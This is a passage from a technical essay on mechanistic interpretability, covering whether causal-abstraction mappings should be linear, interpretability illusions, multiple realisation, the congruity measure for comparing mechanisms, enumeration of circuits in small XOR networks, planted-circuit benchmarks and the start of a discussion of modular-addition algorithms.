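Other supposed examples are weaker. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. A circle does not fit on a line, but it fits in a plane, so a two-dimensional linear map can still swap it. For a model trained on the board game Othello, researchers first reported a non-linear representation of the board and later a linear one. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no case in which a causal variable in a pretrained large language model has a non-linear representation. This makes linearity a reasonable working assumption for such models, but most searches have used linear methods, which would probably have missed a counterexample.

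If a method looks only for linear encodings, its success cannot show that the network encodes everything linearly. Sutter and colleagues noticed that the IIA of linear maps followed the 410-million-parameter model's accuracy during training more closely than the IIA of non-linear maps did. They were inclined to treat this as evidence for linear encoding, but said they could not justify this formally.

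### Trading accuracy against complexity

A researcher could instead allow any map but penalise complexity, so that a simple map with a high IIA counts for more than a complex one. The Pythia results suggest that this measures something real, since simpler maps became sufficient as the model learned the task. However, it is hard to decide how large the penalty should be. If a linear map scores 90% and a four-layer map 99%, the theory of causal abstraction does not determine which result describes the network better.

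Researchers who used probes had the same debate several years earlier, because a powerful probe can learn a property instead of finding it in the network. To address this, they tested whether the probe could memorise arbitrary labels, plotted its accuracy against its complexity, and measured how compactly a probe and its errors could be described. Sutter and colleagues say none of these methods settled the debate.

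### Requiring the map to work on new inputs

A table of answers should fail on inputs that are not in it. In the main IOI experiment, the test sentences were new but used the same names as the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, they could no longer find a working map for the randomly initialised 410-million-parameter model. For the trained model, the non-linear map still gave a perfect IIA and the linear map a fairly high one. So the maps for the random model had probably learned something about particular names, while those for the trained model had found something more general.

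Testing on new inputs is the most informative of the tests so far, though how informative it is depends on how the new inputs differ from the old ones. In the equality task, non-linear maps still exceeded 80% on random networks when tested on freshly drawn vectors. With these maps, the wrong algorithm also scored highly in the networks with planted algorithms, again on data the maps had not been trained on. New inputs expose a flexible map that has memorised answers, but one that has learned to compute a variable from whatever information the activations contain will still pass.

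### Accepting the theorem and asking more of an explanation

Geiger, Harding and Icard keep their definition despite the theorem. They accept that a network can implement every algorithm in this minimal sense, because each mapping lets an experimenter control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every true statement of this kind explains the network's behaviour. An explanation should also predict what the network will do on untested inputs, and perhaps after further training.

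Geiger, Harding and Icard give the example of a child who can judge whether two pairs of shapes and faces show the same relation. If the child really compares each pair and then compares the results, the child should also manage a new version of the task with up and down arrows, provided that the child can tell the arrows apart. For the mapping to allow this, the part that stands for "these two are the same" must take the right value when the arrows appear, without a new entry in a table. They expect this only if the mapping uses parts that are "native" to the way the system works. They point to a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped predict whether a language model would answer unusual versions of a question correctly.

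This position is consistent, but it makes implementation a very weak claim. If a network meets the theorem's conditions, saying that it implements the algorithm adds nothing to saying that it gets the answers right. The control is also less useful than it sounds, because whoever designs the translation in the proof must already know what the algorithm would answer after every swap. On this view, most of what researchers hope to learn from a match must come from the further tests of prediction. Geiger, Harding and Icard expect the right restrictions on mappings to differ between kinds of system and task.

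### Linear maps can mislead too

Even a linear map can create an effect that the network does not normally produce. For example, patching the direction in GPT-2 small's layer-8 MLP changed the model's answers mainly by using variation that is not passed on to later layers. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. As in their three-unit network, the patched direction is a diagonal between two others. Along the "disconnected" direction, activations differ between the two prompts, but the difference does not affect the output. Along the "dormant" direction, a change would affect the output, but activations are the same for both prompts.

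Makelov and colleagues expect a diagonal of this kind in nearly every MLP layer between two components that pass a feature through the residual stream. They find it implausible that all these layers represent the feature. They found the same effect in factual recall, where patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to making a small edit to the weights. This would explain why researchers had been able to change a fact by editing a layer that did not seem to store it.

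According to Sutter and colleagues, Wu and colleagues argued in a 2024 reply that the illusions may result from particular ways of evaluating patches, and that they depend on how one defines causation. The second point seems right. If a cause is anything that changes the output as predicted when someone alters it, then the MLP direction is a cause of the model's answer. It fails only a stricter definition, which also requires a cause to affect the output in ordinary runs. But people who say that a network uses a feature normally have the stricter definition in mind, so the reply does not support that claim about the MLP direction.

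Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, offer a measurement that bears on this dispute. They compare a learned patch with a patch of the whole state at the same place, which involves no learning and so shows what the network itself produces there. Let Δ be the difference between the source and base activations, and let *w* be the gradient, which gives the change in output per unit of change in each activation. For small changes,

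effect of patching the whole state ≈ *w*·Δ

effect of patching along a unit vector *d* ≈ (*w*·*d*)(*d*·Δ)

The effects of patching along a full set of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of patching the whole state. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole state only if the combined effect of the others has the opposite sign. For example, suppose the first coordinate is the disconnected direction and the second is the dormant one, with Δ = (1, 0) and *w* = (0, 1). Patching along the diagonal has an effect of 1/2, and patching along the opposite diagonal has an effect of −1/2. These effects cancel when the whole state is patched, but patching along only one diagonal leaves out the effect that would cancel it.

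DAS usually trains with an objective that keeps rewarding larger effects, so it tends to select directions of this kind. In a test on movie reviews with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, intervening on the direction that DAS found just before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire review did. Across six small models, the ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the objective, so that it targeted the effect of replacing the input, most of the excess disappeared. Inside the models, directions trained with the usual objective had effects at places where patching the whole state had no significant effect.

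IIA can hide exaggerated effects because it measures only whether the answer changed. Comparing a direction's effect with that of the whole state is therefore a useful addition to any DAS result. This comparison detects exaggerated effects, but a direction could have an effect of the right size and still encode the wrong variable.

### When blocks of activations keep their meaning

Once a researcher has matched groups of activations to an algorithm's variables, we can say exactly which changes of coordinates are certain to preserve the match. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) call each group a block. They proved that a change of coordinates preserves every possible match built on the blocks if and only if it consists of invertible changes inside each block, followed by a reordering of the coordinates. The changes inside a block can be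 arbitrarily non-linear.

Problems arise when a mapping mixes two blocks. Suppose *x*1 and *x*2 are each 0 or 1 and each forms its own block. Define a new coordinate *y*1, which is 1 if *x*1 and *x*2 differ and 0 if they agree, and let *y*2 equal *x*2. This loses no information, but setting *x*1 to 0 now means copying the current value of *y*2 into *y*1. An intervention that used to set one variable to a constant now depends on another variable. Reading *x*1 also requires both new coordinates. A particular match can survive some mixing, but this isn't guaranteed in general.

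Zaghw and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it. Four of ten additional autoencoders reconstructed the data well enough to use. The researchers changed one concept by editing a block in a reference autoencoder, then translated the edit into the corresponding block of each of those four autoencoders. The outputs were close to the correct result, with a normalised squared error of at most 0.012.

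The theorem suggests that linearity is the wrong restriction to place on a translation once the blocks are known, because non-linear changes within a block are harmless and a simple rotation across two blocks may not be. But it assumes that the blocks and a correct match have already been found, and it cannot be used to choose among the many matches that an unrestricted translation allows. It also gives no reason to trust the rotations that DAS learns, because these usually mix neurons.

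## When two mechanisms count as the same realisation

To count the circuits that realise a feature, we need a rule for when two circuits are different. If any difference in the weights counts, each training run produces a new circuit and no explanation could be unique. But if we compare only outputs, all networks that solve a task have the same circuit. Philosophers had a similar problem when they asked whether very different brains could be in the same mental state.

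### Pain, corkscrews and rewired ferrets

In 1967, Putnam attacked the theory that each kind of mental state is a single kind of brain state, in the way that water is H₂O. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science recounts, he reasoned that mammals, reptiles and molluscs can presumably all feel pain or hunger, but their brains differ greatly, and reptiles have no mammalian cortex. He concluded that pain is a functional state, defined by its role in the whole organism, and that different physical states can fill this role, which is known as multiple realisation. In 1974, Jerry Fodor extended the argument to every science except basic physics. For example, a law of economics about money covers coins, banknotes and cheques, which have no interesting physical property in common.

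William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale replied in 1999 that this argument compares minds and brains at different levels of detail. Philosophers put human and octopus pain under one broad label, but treated every physical difference between the two brains as a difference in brain state. Neuroscientists classify brains more coarsely. They rely partly on function to decide what counts as one brain area, and they find the same areas in different species. If we describe both minds and brains coarsely, or both finely, many of the supposed examples disappear.

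McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, doubt that this works for artificial networks. Such a network can share a brain area with a person only if we define the area purely by its function. The area would then have several physical realisations, so the same problem would arise for it. But McGrath and Russin deny that multiple realisation makes physical details irrelevant. People can play chess with coconuts, yet an observer who does not know the rules could learn something from seeing that the front-row pieces in an ordinary set all look alike. Similarly, we can learn about an algorithm from a circuit in one model even if other models carry it out differently.

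Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro propose a stricter test in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016). A difference between two things makes them separate realisations only if it concerns how they perform their function and goes beyond the ordinary variation within each type. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains the test with their example of corkscrews. Corkscrews with one lever and corkscrews with two both pull corks, but they count as two realisations because the levers are part of how they do it. The difference between steel and aluminium doesn't count, because it also occurs among corkscrews with the same lever design and doesn't provide a second way of pulling a cork.

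We also have to check that the function is the same. When experimenters redirected the optic nerves of ferrets to the auditory cortex, the ferrets could still see, which looked like a second realisation of sight. However, they saw less well than normal ferrets, and they saw better the more their auditory cortex had come to resemble visual cortex. Polger and Shapiro concluded that the functions were less similar, and the mechanisms less different, than they had first seemed. The reviewer worries that this test makes it too easy to call two mechanisms the same, since it is unclear how much structural similarity is enough.

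The test also applies to the equality task. Suppose two networks both compare the objects within each pair and then compare the results, but use different units. They are like the steel and aluminium corkscrews. A third network, which stores the right answer for each of the 16 possible inputs, is more like a corkscrew with a different lever. It is another realisation of "solves the equality task", but it does not realise "compares the pairs first". Whether we have found multiple realisation therefore depends on which function we name.

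Polger and Shapiro (2023), in *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization*, add that leaving details out of a description does not show that the details could have been different. Physicists ignore most properties of a ball when they calculate how it rolls down a slope, but nobody takes this as evidence of multiple realisation. Similarly, a diagram that shows only attention heads is compatible with many mechanisms inside those heads, but it is no evidence that trained networks use more than one.

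### Changes that only relabel a network

Some differences between networks clearly fail the corkscrew test. In the first layer of the hand-built equality network, we could swap the first and third units, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, and every output would stay the same. In general, let *W*1 and *W*2 be the weights into and out of a hidden layer, and let *P* be a matrix that reorders the units. Then

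(*W*2*P*ᵀ) ReLU(*PW*1*x*) = *W*2 ReLU(*W*1*x*)

The ReLU acts on each unit separately, so reordering the units before it has the same effect as reordering them after it, and *P*ᵀ then restores the original order. Four units have 24 possible orders. For the 3,072 hidden units in one MLP layer of GPT-2 small, the number of possible orders has more than 9,000 digits, and every order gives the same function.

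Rotations work in a similar way wherever there is no nonlinear function in between. If *R* rotates a vector *h*, and *W* is a matrix that takes *h* as its input, then

(*WR*ᵀ)(*Rh*) = *Wh*

The architecture determines which changes to a network leave its function the same. We can rotate the residual stream and its matrices together without changing the function, although in GPT-2 the normalisation steps need some rewriting first. Rotating a layer of ReLU units usually does change the function. For example, a ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), and a rotation by 45 degrees then gives (0.71, 0.71). If the rotation comes first, it gives (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged.

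Rotating the coordinates used to describe a network does not change its mechanism. Two networks whose weights differ only by one of these changes also share the same mechanism. This matters when comparing training runs, since *Features of SAEs are universal* reports that the residual streams of transformers trained from different seeds differed by what looked like a random rotation. Comparing these streams coordinate by coordinate would make them look unrelated.

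Harmless changes include more than reorderings and rotations. We could also split a hidden unit into two copies, each with half the outgoing weight, or add a unit that has no effect on the output. At the other extreme, networks trained on modular addition can use substantially different algorithms, such as the "clock" and the "pizza". The difficult cases lie in between. For example, a network that sorts a list in ascending order and one that sorts it in descending order take different steps, but many people would say they use the same method.

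### Comparing sets of implementations

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. An interpretation here is an algorithm described at a fixed level of detail. A researcher can apply this rule to two models without knowing what either algorithm is.

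We have to fix the level of detail before comparing two mechanisms. Sun and Toneva prove that otherwise any two networks with the same outputs would count as equivalent. One reason is that both fit the coarsest possible description, in which the input leads to the output in a single step. Another is that we could build a third network that runs both side by side and averages their outputs. Each original network would then be a correct but partial description of the third.

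Nobody can list all the implementations of an algorithm, so Sun and Toneva compare samples. Their measure, called congruity, takes two models and works as follows:

1. Make variants of each model by altering components that do not affect its behaviour on the task. These count as further implementations of the same algorithm.
2. Run the models and variants on the same inputs and record their hidden activations.
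3. Check whether the first model's activations are at least as close to those of its own variant as to those of the second model. Score 1 if they are and 0 if not.
4. Do the same for the second model, comparing it with its own variant and with the first model.
5. Repeat with new variants. Let *p*1 and *p*2 be the average scores from steps 3 and 4.

congruity = 1 − |*p*1 + *p*2 − 1|

The distance between two sets of activations is found by fitting the best linear map in each direction and taking the larger of the two remaining errors. Reorderings and rotations are linear maps, so they add nothing to the distance.

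If the models use different algorithms, each should always be closer to its own variants, so both averages are 1 and congruity is 0. If the two sets of variants are indistinguishable, each model should be closer to its own variants only half the time, so both averages are 1/2 and congruity is 1.

The formula can also give 1 when the two sets are distinct. Suppose the variants of one model all lie at the centre of an equilateral triangle, and those of the other lie at its corners. The central variants are always closest to each other, so *p*1 is 1. But a variant at one corner is closer to the centre than to a variant at another corner, so *p*2 is 0. The sum is 1, and so is the congruity, although the sets do not overlap. Reporting *p*1 and *p*2 separately would reveal this.

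### Testing the measure

Sun and Toneva first tried congruity on a task for which they had written six algorithms. The network receives a list of ten numbers, each from 1 to 10, and has to output whether every number appears exactly once. Four of the algorithms sort the list first. One of these then checks that neighbouring numbers all differ by the same amount, and another checks that odd and even numbers alternate. The other two algorithms look for duplicates. One of them replaces each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list and checks whether any two counts are equal. For example, it would turn the shorter list (1, 2, 2) into (0, 1, 1), where the two equal counts show that 2 is repeated.

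The researchers converted each of the six solutions into a transformer, then trained 100 variants of each to reproduce its internal causal structure as well as its answers. The variants had two to six layers and two to eight attention heads per layer, and all 600 were at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between sets of variants of the same solution. It averaged 0.43 among the four sorting solutions and 0.01 between those four and the other two.

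The measure therefore separated networks that gave nearly the same answers, and the intermediate score for the sorting group fits the intuition that those solutions are related. The variants of each solution differed greatly in size, so congruity can't simply have been detecting similar architectures. But the training had forced every variant to follow a known algorithm closely, and networks trained only on the right answers may not follow one as closely.

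The second test used the IOI task and models with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 small and medium use the same circuit, and that Pythia models of different sizes share a circuit that differs from GPT-2's. Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model by replacing the outputs of attention heads outside the circuit with the same heads' outputs on a sentence in which the names were swapped. They compared activations on 200 sentences. Average congruity was 0.73 within one family, 0.92 within the other (they do not say which is which), and 0.13 between the families.

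This result agrees with the earlier circuit studies, and if it holds up, a researcher could study a small Pythia model and apply the results to a large one. However, GPT-2 and Pythia also differ in architecture and training data, so the low score between families may not be due to their algorithms. A better test would include two models from one family that solve the task differently, or models from different families that solve it in the same way. Two of the smaller Pythia models were also an unexplained exception, since each had raised congruity with one of the GPT-2 models.

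In a third experiment, Sun and Toneva compared two tasks within GPT-2, labelling each word's part of speech and predicting the next word. Congruity was 0.48 over all words and punctuation marks, and significantly higher for closing brackets and the marks that end a sentence, which they had expected to depend mostly on grammar. But 0.48 is higher than the average among the sorting solutions, so there seems to be no single score above which two mechanisms count as the same.

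Sun and Toneva also prove bounds intended to link the similarity of activations to the equivalence of algorithms. The lower bound is supposed to show that if two models' activations are far enough apart, their algorithms must differ too. It subtracts three error terms from the distance between the activations, then divides by a positive number. But a lemma in the same paper shows that, under the same assumptions, this distance never exceeds the sum of the three terms, so the lower bound is never above zero and rules nothing out. The upper bound includes the spread of each algorithm's implementations, so it is informative only when that spread is small. For now, the case for congruity rests on the experiments.

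### Does an explanation have to be unique?

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ask whether the field's criteria guarantee a unique explanation of a behaviour. Sun and Toneva read their answer as no, because one circuit can fit several algorithms and one algorithm can fit several circuits. How much this matters depends on what one thinks an explanation is for.

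Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, hold that a network does have a unique explanation, which they call the "ur-explanation". This is an idealised account of the network's behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned. A human explanation is faithful to the extent that its steps match the network's activations layer by layer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt the argument for scientific realism that it would be a miracle if very successful theories were far from the truth. They infer that a network that predicts new data well has probably captured something real about the world, and that an explanation that predicts the network's activations well has probably captured something real about the network.

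Uniqueness matters in practice because two algorithms that agree on every tested input may disagree on the next one, and people who rely on the network need to know which algorithm it will follow. The argument from miracles suggests that the network has some structure to find, but there could be several accurate accounts of that structure, so the argument does not establish uniqueness. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves say that the best explanation depends on the interpreter's goals and the chosen scale of precision. They can still say that these explanations all approximate one ideal, but someone with two rival circuits would not know which was closer to it.

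Others would accept any explanation that is useful enough. In *The Autonomy of Psychology and Beyond*, Polger and Shapiro defend a similar pluralism about the sciences in general. They think several sciences of the same thing are legitimate as long as each gives causal explanations, which identify what makes a difference to the outcome. Pluralism suits the way people use interpretability, because a rough account may be enough to steer a model, while a guarantee about the model's behaviour needs a much more precise one. It would be odd to call the rough account false just because it is rough.

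An explanation can be useful for one purpose and misleading for another. For example, the direction that Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2 small's MLP layer is useful for controlling the model's answer but a poor guide to what the model does without intervention. Two useful explanations can also predict different results for an experiment nobody has run, and we can't tell which to believe from how useful they have been so far.

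Sun and Toneva aim to identify a whole class of equivalent mechanisms rather than a single mechanism. If two circuits differ only by a rotation, asking which is the true one is as pointless as asking whether Celsius or Fahrenheit gives the real temperature. This seems the most promising of the three positions, because it allows harmless differences between mechanisms without treating every rival explanation as harmless.

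Grouping mechanisms into a class requires someone to decide beforehand which differences are harmless. If the class allows every translation between network and algorithm, it includes all networks with the same outputs. If it allows only one fixed translation and describes the network in full detail, each setting of the weights forms its own class. Congruity does not remove the need for this decision, because the choice of variants in its first step already determines which changes count as preserving the algorithm. There may also be more than one reasonable choice. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) proposes several respects in which mechanisms in different models could correspond, and it examines where certain attention heads appear in a model and when they develop during training. Two heads might do the same job in different layers.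 A researcher who wants to predict behaviour could treat them as the same, but one who wants to know which layer to edit could not.

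## Small networks in which every explanation can be checked

A large language model has too many possible circuits to list, so a researcher who finds one that works does not know how many others would work equally well. But a computer can test every possible circuit in a network with only a few units. Méloux and colleagues did this for small networks trained on logic gates, which take inputs of 0 or 1 and output 0 or 1.

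The main example is XOR, whose output is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. It therefore has 6 + 9 + 3 = 18 connections, and there are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 ways to choose which connections to keep and which to delete.

### Circuit first or algorithm first

Researchers usually search for an explanation in one of two ways. Some look for a circuit that reproduces the behaviour on its own, then work out what its parts compute. Others start with an algorithm and look for the parts of the network that carry the algorithm's variables, as DAS does. Méloux and colleagues call these strategies "where-then-what" and "what-then-where", and tried both on the XOR network.

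A search that started with circuits found 85 that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. Each circuit was then interpreted as a set of logic gates. A unit's activations are rarely exactly 0 or 1, so an interpretation has to specify which activations count as 0 and which as 1, and the choice affects which gate the unit seems to compute. On average, 535.8 interpretations fitted each circuit, which makes about 45,500 for the whole network.

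When they started with algorithms, they considered only two candidates and assigned each algorithm's variables to groups of units. A mapping was perfect if its IIA was 100%, and minimal if it included no unnecessary units. They found 159 perfect minimal mappings in total for the two algorithms.

### Two readings of one XOR network

A blog post about the study, *Paper Spotlight* (2025), gives a simpler XOR network whose weights are easy to check by hand. It has a single hidden layer of three units. Each unit acts almost like a switch, so we can write the network as

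*h*1 = 1 if *x*1 > 1/2

*h*2 = 1 if *x*2 > 1/2

*h*3 = 1 if *x*1 + *x*2 > 3/2

*y* = 1 if *h*1 + *h*2 − 2*h*3 > 1/2

with every value 0 otherwise. In the post, two students explain this network in different ways. NAND, in the second explanation, is the opposite of AND, so it is 0 only when both inputs are 1.

```
OR reading                      AND reading

x1 AND NOT x2 ──┐               x1 NAND x2 ──┐
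                ├── OR ── y                  ├── AND ── y
x2 AND NOT x1 ──┘               x1 OR x2 ────┘
```

In the OR reading, the inner variables are *a*1 = *h*1 − *h*3 and *a*2 = *h*2 − *h*3. In the AND reading, they are *b*1 = 1 − *h*3 and *b*2 = *h*1 + *h*2 − *h*3.

| Input | *h*1, *h*2, *h*3 | *a*1, *a*2 | *b*1, *b*2 | *y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
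| (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |

The output rule can be written as "*a*1 + *a*2 > 1/2", which is an OR gate, or as "*b*1 + *b*2 > 3/2", which is an AND gate. The hidden layer represents different things under the two readings. The *a* variables distinguish (0, 1) from (1, 0) but not (0, 0) from (1, 1), and the *b* variables do the reverse.

Swapping values does not tell us which reading is right if we allow any linear change of coordinates. For example, copying *a*1 from a run on (1, 0) into a run on (0, 1) makes both *a* variables 1, which never happens in an ordinary run. Their sum is 2, so the output is 1, as it would be for an OR gate. Copying *b*1 from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (0, 0) makes both *b* variables 0, and the output is 0, as it would be for an AND gate. By the same reasoning, every other swap also gives the expected output,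 so both readings have an IIA of 100%.

The example does not support the post's conclusion that the existence of a true mechanism is subjective. If each variable must have its own group of whole units, the AND reading still works, with NAND assigned to *h*3 and OR to *h*1 and *h*2 together. If *h*3 is 1, the output is 0 whatever the values of the other two units. If *h*3 is 0, the output is 1 whenever either of the others is 1. The OR reading fails because no single unit determines "*x*1 AND NOT *x*2" or "*x*2 AND NOT *x*1". Each would need at least two units, and the layer has only three.

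There is some reason to require whole units here, since the nonlinear function makes them more than an arbitrary choice of axes. But a network might spread a variable across several overlapping sets of units, and then the requirement would exclude the right explanation. It also usually leaves more than one explanation. The 159 mappings in the enumeration study already met this requirement, since they assigned variables to groups of units.

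### Larger networks and other tasks

The number of explanations grows quickly with the width of the hidden layers. Between the narrowest and widest networks that Méloux and colleagues tested, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started with algorithms. Training a network on several gates at once lowered the counts, perhaps because it left fewer spare units, but there was generally still more than one explanation. In a network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, they found 3,209 circuits.

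*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* also trained small networks on logic tasks and confirmed that wider hidden layers have significantly more equivalent circuits. Language models cannot be searched as thoroughly, but *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that the problem seems to persist in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that alternative groups of neurons are more common when a model has low confidence in its answer.

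### How many of these are real rivals?

Some pairs of explanations in these counts may not conflict. In the hand-built XOR network, the connections from *x*2 to *h*1 and from *x*1 to *h*2 have a weight of zero. We can include or leave out each of them, which gives four perfect circuits. Removing any other connection makes the network fail on some input, so all four circuits contain the same working parts, and calling them four mechanisms would be misleading.

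Interpretations can also differ only in their labels. If we decide that a unit's high activations stand for 0 instead of 1, an AND gate becomes a NAND gate, and we have to change the next gate to compensate. The new diagram makes the same predictions as the old one. Two accounts can also describe the same circuit at different levels of detail, which Sun and Toneva accept as necessary for a meaningful comparison.

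Explanations are rivals in a stronger sense if they predict different results for some intervention, or if they assign the same step to different parts of the network at the same level of detail. If we require whole units, the OR and AND readings are rivals because only one of them fits. The totals do not separate such cases from relabellings, so the 45,500 interpretations shouldn't all be counted as competing theories of the network.

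Even a network with a simple mechanism can contain many perfect circuits. In the experiments on mechanistic uniqueness, as the task became simpler, the networks had a single causal pathway but more and more redundant circuits. This suggests that the number of perfect circuits partly measures how much of the network the task doesn't need.

### Whether sparsity or stricter tests would help

Preferring the smallest circuit does not always leave a single explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a later paper from the group behind the enumeration study, reports that many incompatible circuits in that study remain after this step. The paper also gives a very small example. An input *X* is 0 or 1, two units *A* and *B* each copy it, and the output *Y* is 1 if either unit is 1. Setting either one of the units to zero leaves *Y* equal to *X*, so *A* alone and *B* alone are both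 perfect circuits of the smallest possible size. Exchanging the two units leaves the network unchanged, so no preference that treats them alike can choose between them.

We learn more by intervening. If we set *A* to 1 while *X* is 0, the network outputs 1, but a circuit consisting of *B* alone predicts 0. Setting *B* to 1 rules out *A* alone in the same way. Only the circuit with both units predicts every result, so it is the best explanation here, although a preference for small circuits would have ruled it out.

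Training networks to be sparse does not solve the problem either. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness* found only a weak correlation between uniqueness and methods that encourage sparsity, such as penalising large weights. There may also be no sparse circuit to find. *Compressed Computation* (2025) studied a small network that has to compute the AND of every pair of its inputs. Even when the network had enough neurons to use a separate one for each pair, it spread the computation for every pair over all of them, and each neuron contributed usefully to every output. Spreading the computation reduced the error, so the lack of separate circuits was not simply due to a shortage of neurons.

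Stricter causal tests seem more promising. Adding an intervention may reduce the number of explanations that pass every test perfectly, and can never increase it. In the example with *A* and *B*, we know which interventions separate the candidates because we know how the network works. In a large network, a backup pathway may operate only on certain inputs, so a researcher wouldn't know in advance which interventions would reveal it. The experiments with non-linear maps also showed that a high IIA for one hypothesis does not rule out another.

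The salmon in the paper's title comes from a 2009 brain-scanning study, in which a standard analysis seemed to find responses to human emotions in a dead fish. The enumeration study similarly found explanations even for random networks. The later paper therefore recommends running the same analysis on copies of the network with random weights and counting how often the copies score at least as well as the trained network. In one test, probes for the sentiment of film reviews did better than guessing at every layer of BERT, but they were not statistically distinguishable at any layer from probes on 100 randomised copies. This comparison is good at catching false discoveries, but it doesn't show which of two explanations is right when both score better on the trained network than on the random copies.

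### Networks with a planted answer

Searching through every explanation shows how many fit, but not which of them a discovery method should find, so some researchers have built networks from an algorithm they chose beforehand. Tracr, a tool that Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, converts programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to what attention heads and MLP layers can do. For example, one program computes the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. An MLP layer marks each token as 1 if it is an x and 0 if not, and an attention head then averages the marks.

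We know what every part of such a transformer is for, but it looks very different from a trained one. Most of its weights and activations are zero, and none of its features are in superposition. A method could succeed on it just by finding the nonzero parts.

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained more realistic networks to follow known circuits. They started from interchange intervention training, an existing method that swaps activations between inputs during training and penalises the network if its output differs from the program's. The method never swaps components outside the planned circuit, so those components can still affect the output. Suppose the program computes 3*x* + 2, and one unit in the network does so too. Two other units could hold *x* and −*x*, which cancel in the output. The network would pass every swap of the planned unit, but changing just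 one of the other two would change the output.

To close the gap, the researchers also swapped components outside the circuit and penalised any effect on the output. They trained the networks until both kinds of swap gave the right result every time on the validation data. The collection contains 86 networks, one of which follows a simplified IOI circuit. One of its layers finds the repeated name, the next passes this information on, and a third raises the logits of all names except the repeated one. Swapping a component of this circuit changed the answer in 48% to 100% of cases, depending on the component, compared with at most 0.1% for anything outside it.

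Gupta and colleagues then ran five discovery methods on 16 of the other networks. They measured how reliably each method ranked connections in the planted circuit above the remaining ones:

- ACDC works backwards from the output and removes each connection that has little effect when ablated. It did significantly better than three of the other methods.
- Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effects of all connections at once from gradients, and it did poorly. The gradients in these networks were very small, possibly because of how the researchers had trained them.
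- EAP with integrated gradients, which averages the gradients over several intermediate points, was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC.
- Subnetwork probing, which learns which parts to keep, came in two versions, one for components and one for connections. ACDC beat both, although an earlier comparison on hand-found circuits had shown no clear difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing.

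Testing methods on planted circuits can reveal differences between them that testing on circuits found by hand does not. But each network is tiny and performs a single task, so a method that works here could still fail in a language model whose components are each involved in many tasks. Failure is more informative. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that cannot recover these circuits will not give faithful results in larger models.

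The planted circuit is also less complete than the swaps suggest. When the researchers set components to zero instead, some outside the circuit had large effects. In one network, zeroing a typical outside component changed the output noticeably in 75% of cases. Gupta and colleagues concede that the circuits may be "not entirely true", but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. These effects probably occur because training allows an outside component to add the same value for every input. Swapping inputs preserves that value, while zeroing the component removes it. Such a component carries no information about the input, so it isn't a rival mechanism, though the rest of the network may depend on it.

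Even when the swaps work perfectly, the training shows only that the planted algorithm fits, because it does not test other algorithms. The benchmark's circuits also consist of whole attention heads and MLP layers, so they do not show how each component works internally.

Planting an answer can still rule out particular rivals. Suppose an engineer builds XOR with two hidden units, one for "*x*1 AND NOT *x*2" and one for "*x*2 AND NOT *x*1". Both units are 0 for the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1), but the NAND and OR gates in the AND reading each change value between those inputs. No translation could recover the gates' values from the two units, so the AND reading is impossible in this network. In the three-unit network, an engineer could have planted the OR reading and confirmed it with linear swaps, but the AND reading would have passed the same test.

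## Networks trained on modular addition and group operations

When a network is trained only on correct answers, nobody knows in advance which algorithm it will learn. For a few tasks, however, the mathematics is simple enough that each candidate algorithm gives an exact formula for the logits that researchers can compare with the trained network.

The most studied of these tasks is modular addition. Given two numbers *a* and *b*, the network must output the remainder when *a* + *b* is divided by a fixed number *p*. On a clock face, where *p* is 12, 10 + 3 = 1. Most of the experiments use *p* = 59, which gives 3,481 possible input pairs, few enough to test them all.

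### The clock and the pizza

Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out the first of these algorithms from a small transformer, and *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named it the clock. The network maps each number *a* to the point (cos *wa*, sin *wa*) on a circle, where *w* = 2π*k*/*p* and the whole number *k* is the frequency. Consecutive numbers are next to each other on the circle at frequency 1 and 17 places apart at frequency 17.

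To add two numbers, the algorithm adds their angles, using the addition formulas from trigonometry:

cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*

sin *w*(*a* + *b*) = sin *wa* cos *wb* + cos *wa* sin *wb*

The last layer takes the dot product of the resulting point with the point for every possible answer *c*:

clock logit for *c* = cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

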